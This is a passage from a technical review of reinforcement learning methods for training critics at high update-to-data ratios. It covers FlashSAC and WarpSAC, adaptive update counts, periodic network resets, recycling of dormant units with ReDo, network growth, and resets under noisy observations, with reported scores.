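| 1 | 100% | 1 | 3 updates |
| 4 | 75% | 3 | 20 updates |
| 16 | 62.5% | 10 | 144 updates |

These numbers are only illustrative, but in any fit with a floor, each further reduction in data requires more updates than the last. The calculation assumes a fixed batch size, whereas Rybkin and colleagues used smaller batches at high ratios, which somewhat reduces the compute needed for the extra updates.

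Haarnoja and colleagues' walking robot took about 45 milliseconds per step, and a SimbaV2 update in *R2R2* took about 10 milliseconds, so a step on the robot took as long as about four updates. If only time counted, the ratio that minimises total time in the example would be only about 1.3. A higher ratio makes sense if the learner can work while the robot moves, because about four updates per step then add no time, or if wear and supervision make each step much more expensive than its duration suggests.

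### Larger networks and far fewer updates

When environment steps are very easy to collect, the same reasoning favours ratios well below 1. FlashSAC collects data from 1,024 simulators in parallel and makes only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions. It compensates for the few updates with batches of 2,048, a buffer of 10 million transitions and networks of 2.5 million parameters. On average, the learner draws each transition 2 × 2,048/1,024 = 4 times, compared with 256 in standard SAC. A run of 50 million environment steps contains about 98,000 updates, while a run of 500,000 steps at a ratio of 32 would contain 16 million.

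The critic combines most of the methods above. Each residual block applies batch normalisation before its nonlinearities. A final RMS normalisation, which divides the features by their root mean square, keeps their size fixed. The critic outputs a distribution over a limited range of returns, and its weight vectors are rescaled to unit length after each update.

Kim and colleagues added these components one at a time to a plain critic on four robot tasks. Weight, feature and gradient norms stopped growing out of control, the loss became better conditioned with each addition, and performance rose. Weight normalisation contributed only a modest part of the performance gain.

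On the same tasks, lower update ratios, larger batches and larger networks all sped up learning in wall-clock time. This does not show that fewer updates make better use of each transition. In single-environment benchmarks, where data arrive slowly, Kim and colleagues raised the ratio to 1 and used batches of 512. FlashSAC still outperformed SimbaV2 and TD-MPC2 on their representative tasks. With FlashSAC, a real humanoid robot could also walk on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training in simulation, compared with about three hours with PPO.

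Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested in *WarpSAC* whether FlashSAC still needs all its safeguards when data are plentiful. They switched off only the rescaling of the weights. The agent usually did better with rescaling when it used one environment at a time, but with thousands of parallel simulations it often did as well or better without rescaling, especially when the network had a single residual block.

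Their explanation is that small weights limit how sharply the Q-value can change between inputs. If the buffer covers few actions, this limit reduces wild extrapolation to the missing ones, where divergence tends to begin. If the buffer covers most actions, the limit mainly makes the values harder to fit. The bound behind this argument is loose, because a layer of 256 unit-length weight vectors can still stretch some inputs up to 16-fold. One exception to the pattern was the Gym humanoid, where the agent finished slightly higher without weight rescaling even though data were scarce.

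WarpSAC also changes which transitions the learner draws. A transition of age A gets the sampling weight

max(w_min, 1 − A/T)

where T sets how fast the weight declines and w_min keeps old data from disappearing. This counteracts the heavy reuse of early transitions, which no normalisation of the critic can correct. In the single-environment agent, this is the only difference from FlashSAC, and it raised the area under the learning curve by 4.5 per cent across nine environments. Small networks benefited most. With one residual block, the return on humanoid running rose from 210 to 467.

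In 14 environments with parallel simulation, the gain was 23.1 per cent, but the version used there also drops weight rescaling and the second critic. On a task where a humanoid carries a box, the success rate rose from 19.8 to 96.4 per cent. Removing the second critic did not help everywhere, and on rough terrain the single-critic agent was less consistent than the versions with two.

### Adjusting the ratio during training

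All these agents use a ratio fixed in advance. Shah and colleagues instead vary the number of updates with the critic's error. After each environment step, the learner keeps drawing batches and updating the critic until the squared error on a batch falls below 0.001, or until it has made 100 updates. They compared this rule with fixed critic ratios of 1, 10 and 100 on a task built from water treatment plant data, where the agent tunes a pump controller.

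A fixed ratio of 1 was the least reliable. With ten actor updates per step, its results varied between runs about 11 times as much as the adaptive rule's for Gaussian policies, and about five times as much for policies based on the beta distribution. Fixed ratios of 10 and 100 performed comparably to the adaptive rule, so the rule's main advantage is removing the need to find a good ratio by trial. Separately, raising the number of actor updates improved beta policies but made Gaussian ones less stable.

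This task has no next state, so the critic learns from observed rewards without bootstrapping, and a small error means that it is accurate. The critic can also reach the error threshold, because the noise added to the reward has a variance of only 0.0001.

Shah and colleagues expect adaptive updating to help in ordinary reinforcement learning too, but they caution that the TD error is only a stand-in for the error in the values. A uniform overestimate barely shows in the TD error, so the rule may stop updating too early. If the values are diverging, the TD error keeps growing and the rule makes the maximum number of updates at every step, which would probably speed up the divergence. The rule therefore seems safest with a critic whose architecture limits its Q-values.

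## Resetting networks and recycling units

Penalties and normalisation keep a critic from deteriorating. A reset instead replaces the deteriorated weights with new random ones, so the agent loses its learned behaviour but keeps the experience stored in its replay buffer. Nikishin and colleagues proposed resetting at regular intervals as a remedy for primacy bias, and this became a common way to train at high update-to-data ratios.

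### Why a new network can learn what the old one could not

An untrained critic has few of the faults that build up during training. Its random features spread over many directions, most of its units respond to some inputs, and its Q-values are small. If the target network is also new, the first targets are close to the observed rewards. The new critic can train on the whole buffer before the agent has collected much more data. At 32 updates per environment step, it makes 96,000 updates in 3,000 steps. Nikishin and colleagues found that returns recovered within a few thousand steps of a reset on tasks where plain SAC already did well. On harder tasks, returns went on to exceed their level before the reset.

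After a reset, the new network could fail the same way as the old one, but it starts with a better buffer. The first critic began training on a few thousand transitions from a nearly random policy, whereas a critic that starts at step 200,000 has 200,000 transitions, many from a more competent policy. If divergence depends on how well the buffer covers states and actions, as Hussing and colleagues suspect, later networks should be at less risk.

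Nikishin and colleagues tested some other explanations with DrQ, the version of SAC that learns from images. When they also emptied the buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch, so it needs the stored data to recover. When they reset the weights to their initial values, the agent did as well as with new random weights, so the benefit of resets does not come from replacing a poor initialization.

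Resets normally clear Adam's running averages as well as the weights, but this adds little to their benefit. Keeping the old averages for the new weights gave almost the same results. Old gradients lose most of their weight in both averages within about 1,000 updates, which is short compared with the time between resets.

Restored rank cannot explain every success either. SPR, an Atari agent that learns partly by predicting its own future features, did best when Nikishin and colleagues reset only its final linear layer. Such a reset at first leaves the features unchanged, including their rank and dormant units. The benefit must come from discarding the old final weights, or from the different gradients that reach the features through the new ones. Resetting the whole network noticeably lowered SPR's scores, perhaps because features for images take longer to relearn than features for a robot's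 sensor readings.

### Reset schedules and scores

Nikishin and colleagues reset all of SAC's networks every 200,000 environment steps. They used the same interval for DrQ but reset only the last three of its seven layers, and they reset SPR's final layer every 20,000 steps. The table gives interquartile mean returns for SAC on ten DeepMind Control tasks.

| Updates per step | Updates between resets | SAC | SAC with resets |
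|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 million | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 1.8 million | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 6.4 million | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 25.6 million | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 51.2 million | 39 | 520 |

At an update-to-data ratio of 32, resets more than doubled the score. At a ratio of 1, they seem to have lowered it, though the confidence intervals overlap. Each new network had only 200,000 updates before the next reset and probably spent too many of them relearning. Weight decay and dropout were poor substitutes for resets. At their best settings, SAC scored 412 with weight decay and 219 with dropout, both below plain SAC.

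Resets also raised DrQ's best score from 569 to 762. On Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, they raised SPR's interquartile mean from 0.38 to 0.48, where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Scores improved on 18 of the games. The ordinary mean rose much more, from 0.58 to 0.91, but over half of the increase came from a single game, Up N Down.

For DrQ, the first reset brought most of the benefit. One reset was enough on some tasks, while others needed resets throughout training. Nikishin and colleagues recommend 3 to 10 resets per run.

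If resets are a fixed number of environment steps apart, a high ratio means far more updates between them. D'Oro and colleagues argue that a network's ability to learn declines with each update, so at a high ratio the network may lose that ability before the agent has collected enough data. Their agents, SR-SAC and SR-SPR (SR stands for "scaled by resetting"), therefore reset after fewer environment steps at higher ratios. The version of SR-SAC in the reinforcement learning library nnabla-rl resets every 2.56 million updates by default. That is every 80,000 environment steps at a ratio of 32, or six times in a run of 500,000 steps, and every 10,000 steps at a ratio of 256.

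SR-SAC typically runs at a ratio of 32 with full resets, the configuration that *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* used as a baseline. SR-SPR reached a ratio of 16 on Atari, according to *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (2024). In a thread about the work, D'Oro (2023) wrote that the two agents made four times as many updates as similar methods and had the best sample efficiency of any model-free agents at the time. The agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster* later surpassed SR-SPR on Atari, needing only a fifth as many samples to reach human-level performance.

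With 100 updates between environment steps, training is close to offline learning, so D'Oro and colleagues tested whether the agent could make some of its updates without collecting new data. It could make some this way but not too many, and even a tiny amount of new data made a difference. This fits the evidence that a critic needs new experience to correct its estimates for actions missing from the buffer.

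### Recycling dormant units

A full reset discards working units along with dormant ones. Sokar and colleagues proposed a more selective method, ReDo, which stands for "recycling dormant neurons". It works as follows:

1. Every 1,000 training steps, compute each unit's dormancy score on a batch of 64 states.
2. Give every unit with a score of τ or less new incoming weights, drawn from the distribution used at initialisation.
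3. Set the outgoing weights of those units to zero.
4. Resume ordinary training.

At τ = 0, recycling leaves the network's output unchanged, provided the recycled units are silent on all inputs. Suppose such a unit outputs h and has an outgoing weight u, so it contributes u·h to the next layer. Before recycling, h is zero. Afterwards, h may be positive, but u is zero, so the contribution is still zero. A unit that is silent on the 64 sampled states may be active on other states, and recycling it can change the network's output there.

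The recycled unit can start learning immediately, even though its outgoing weight u starts at zero. The gradient for u is proportional to the unit's activation h, which is no longer always zero, so the first update can change u. For example, if the unit feeds the Q-value directly, h = 0.6, the critic's estimate is 1 below its target and the learning rate is 0.1, u becomes 0.06. Once u is nonzero, the incoming weights receive gradient too, starting with the second update. In the last hidden layer, the unit also replaces a column of zeros in the feature matrix, so the rank can rise before the unit affects the Q-values.

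Sokar and colleagues also tried random outgoing weights, which lowered scores because they changed the network's output. In most experiments they set the threshold τ to 0.1, which worked better than 0 or 0.025. A unit just below the threshold still contributes a little, so recycling it changes the output slightly.

ReDo was tested with DQN on 17 Atari games, at update-to-data ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, for 10 million frames. Plain DQN's scores collapsed as the ratio rose, but with ReDo they improved. The pattern was similar with targets that included three steps of observed reward instead of one, and with a larger residual network. It was also similar for DrQ(ε), a more sample-efficient Atari agent, at ratios from 1 to 8 on the 26 games of Atari 100k.

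Another test kept the total number of updates fixed, so an agent at a higher ratio saw fewer frames. With ReDo, DQN scored almost as well at a ratio of 1 after 2.5 million frames as at a ratio of 0.25 after 10 million, whereas without ReDo it scored lower at the higher ratio.

Performance depends heavily on which units are recycled. Sokar and colleagues compared ReDo's rule with recycling random units or the units with the highest scores. Every 1,000 steps, each method recycled the same share of units, starting at 10 per cent and falling gradually to zero. Performance collapsed with both alternatives. Setting an active unit's outgoing weights to zero removes something the network uses and then has to relearn. Liu and colleagues, who choose units by their gradients, limited recycling to 5 per cent of units on the Humanoid task, presumably to avoid replacing too much at once.

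At a ratio of 1, ReDo also did better than periodic resets and weight decay, which performed about equally. According to the paper's appendix, the resets covered only the last layer, which would leave every dormant hidden unit unchanged. (The main text says they covered the penultimate layer.) The experiment therefore does not show that ReDo is better than resetting the whole network.

ReDo did not improve standard SAC's returns on four simulated robot tasks, while resets and weight decay lowered them in most cases. Sokar and colleagues suggest that SAC's networks are larger than these tasks require, so dormant units do not hurt performance. ReDo raised the return on Ant from 3,964 to 4,472 with layers half as wide, and from 2,016 to 2,114 with layers a quarter as wide, but both gains are within the variation between runs. The evidence for recycling units is therefore much stronger for DQN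 than for the actor-critic agents used in most high-ratio experiments.

### Growing the network

A network can also gain capacity from connections it did not use before. In *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) start with 25 per cent of the full network and add connections during training. They choose the missing connections with the largest gradients, since those would reduce the loss fastest. After each round of growth, they prune some of the fully dormant units, and the removed connections can be added back later.

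*Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared its method with periodic resets, ReDo, layer normalisation and a one-off expansion of the network. All the agents used TD3, and Neuroplastic Expansion did best on four of five simulated robots. Using it only in the critic reduced performance less than using it only in the actor. These experiments tested long runs and changing tasks, not high update-to-data ratios.

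Growing the network also caused a problem late in training, when some HalfCheetah agents could no longer stand up after a fall. Liu and colleagues attribute this to forgetting and sample the oldest quarter of the buffer more often once the number of active units nearly stops changing. Kang and colleagues' Forget and Grow method also enlarges the network, but it reduces the influence of early experience because a high-ratio agent already trains on it too much. A high-ratio agent that keeps all its data seems more likely to overuse early experience than to forget it.

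### What resets cost

Returns drop after every reset. In simulation this matters little if the agent recovers quickly, but a real robot may fall and be damaged. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the new network offline before it acts, or mixing the actions of the old and new agents for a while.

*Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) uses several agents instead of one. If a single agent would reset every T steps at a ratio of 1, an ensemble of N agents at a ratio of U has a reset every

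T/(N × U) steps

With T = 400,000, N = 2 and U = 4, a reset happens every 50,000 steps. If the two agents take turns, each one resets every 100,000 steps, and the other can act while it recovers. The drawback is the extra computation needed to train several agents.

Resets also depend on the replay buffer. Hussing and colleagues argue that resetting the whole network is counterproductive when the agent cannot store all its past experience, because it loses any knowledge held only in the weights. A partial buffer can be enough, since resets improved DrQ even though it stored only its latest 100,000 transitions to save memory. However, those resets left DrQ's early layers intact, and 100,000 transitions may be too few for a task with more varied situations.

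For a reset to help, the replay buffer usually has to contain some rewarded experience. On a sparse-reward task where the agent must swing up and balance a pole, DrQ without resets learned nothing, although about 2 per cent of the trajectories in its buffer reached the goal. With resets, it learned a nearly optimal policy. If the agent had never earned any reward before the reset, the new critic would have had only zero rewards to fit, and the reset would have helped only if the new policy happened to explore better.

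The simulated dog tasks may be a related case. Resets did not help SAC there, but normalising the features did, so the agent was able to collect useful experience. Without normalisation, the critics probably failed before their policies had collected much of it, so each reset network again had to learn from poor data in the replay buffer.

### Resets with noisy observations and actions

Most of this evidence comes from simulators without noise. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added random noise to the observations or actions in three DeepMind Control tasks. They trained SAC for a million steps at update-to-data ratios of 1, 4 and 8, with layer normalisation, resets every 200,000 steps, both, or neither.

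To measure plasticity, they copied the critic during training and gave it targets slightly different from its current outputs:

y = f(x) + sin(ε), with ε drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π

They then trained the copy for a fixed number of steps and calculated the share of the initial loss that it removed:

P = (L_before − L_after) / L_before

The average of sin² is ½, so L_before is about 0.5 for any critic, which makes scores from different stages of training comparable. A critic that cuts the loss to 0.1 scores 0.8. The test is harder to interpret for a diverged critic, because changes of at most 1 are tiny compared with its Q-values, so a low score may partly reflect the size of its outputs.

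Plasticity loss was strongest very early in training, and observation noise made it worse on the two harder tasks, in which a four-legged robot runs and a humanoid walks. On the four-legged robot, runs that kept more plasticity tended to reach higher returns. On the easier task, in which a two-legged robot runs, noise kept critics more plastic on average, and higher plasticity was weakly associated with lower returns. Bordne and Biedenkapp suspect that mild noise kept the agent from settling too early on a simple behaviour.

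Resets gave the highest average score across the three tasks at every level of observation noise, and their advantage over plain SAC grew with the noise. Similarly, Nikishin and colleagues had found that resets helped SPR more when its targets summed rewards over more steps and so varied more. But at the highest noise level, all four versions of SAC, including the one with resets, did about equally badly on the humanoid.

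Adding layer normalisation to resets made the results worse at all three levels of observation noise. Bordne and Biedenkapp looked more closely at the two harder tasks, using an update-to-data ratio of 4 and the strongest observation noise. With resets alone, plasticity dropped after each reset, but less each time, until the drop was negligible. This would be expected if later networks benefit from a better replay buffer. When layer normalisation was added, plasticity dropped after every reset and slowly declined over the whole run.

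Under action noise, resets with layer normalisation did better than resets alone, so the results are not a general case against combining the two. The study used only five seeds per setting. It also compared each method at its best update ratio, so it does not isolate the effect of making more updates.

In the worst failure, on the four-legged robot with strong observation noise, plain SAC's Q-values diverged and training did not recover. Layer normalisation mainly prevented such divergence but allowed some loss of plasticity, whereas resets helped with both. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that in noisy environments, keeping the values stable matters more than preventing the agent from overfitting its early data.

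### Resets in current agents

Not all current agents need resets. BRO still relies on them, while SimbaV2 and CrossQ with weight normalisation do without them, even at higher update-to-data ratios. FlashSAC makes so few updates per transition that much of the original reason for resetting no longer applies.

Resets remain more useful when the task changes, because weights suited to an old task can interfere with learning a new one. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) tests resetting only part of the network in this setting. It uses SAC with an update-to-data ratio of 4 on a sequence of simplified Atari games and 8 on a sequence of robot-arm tasks.
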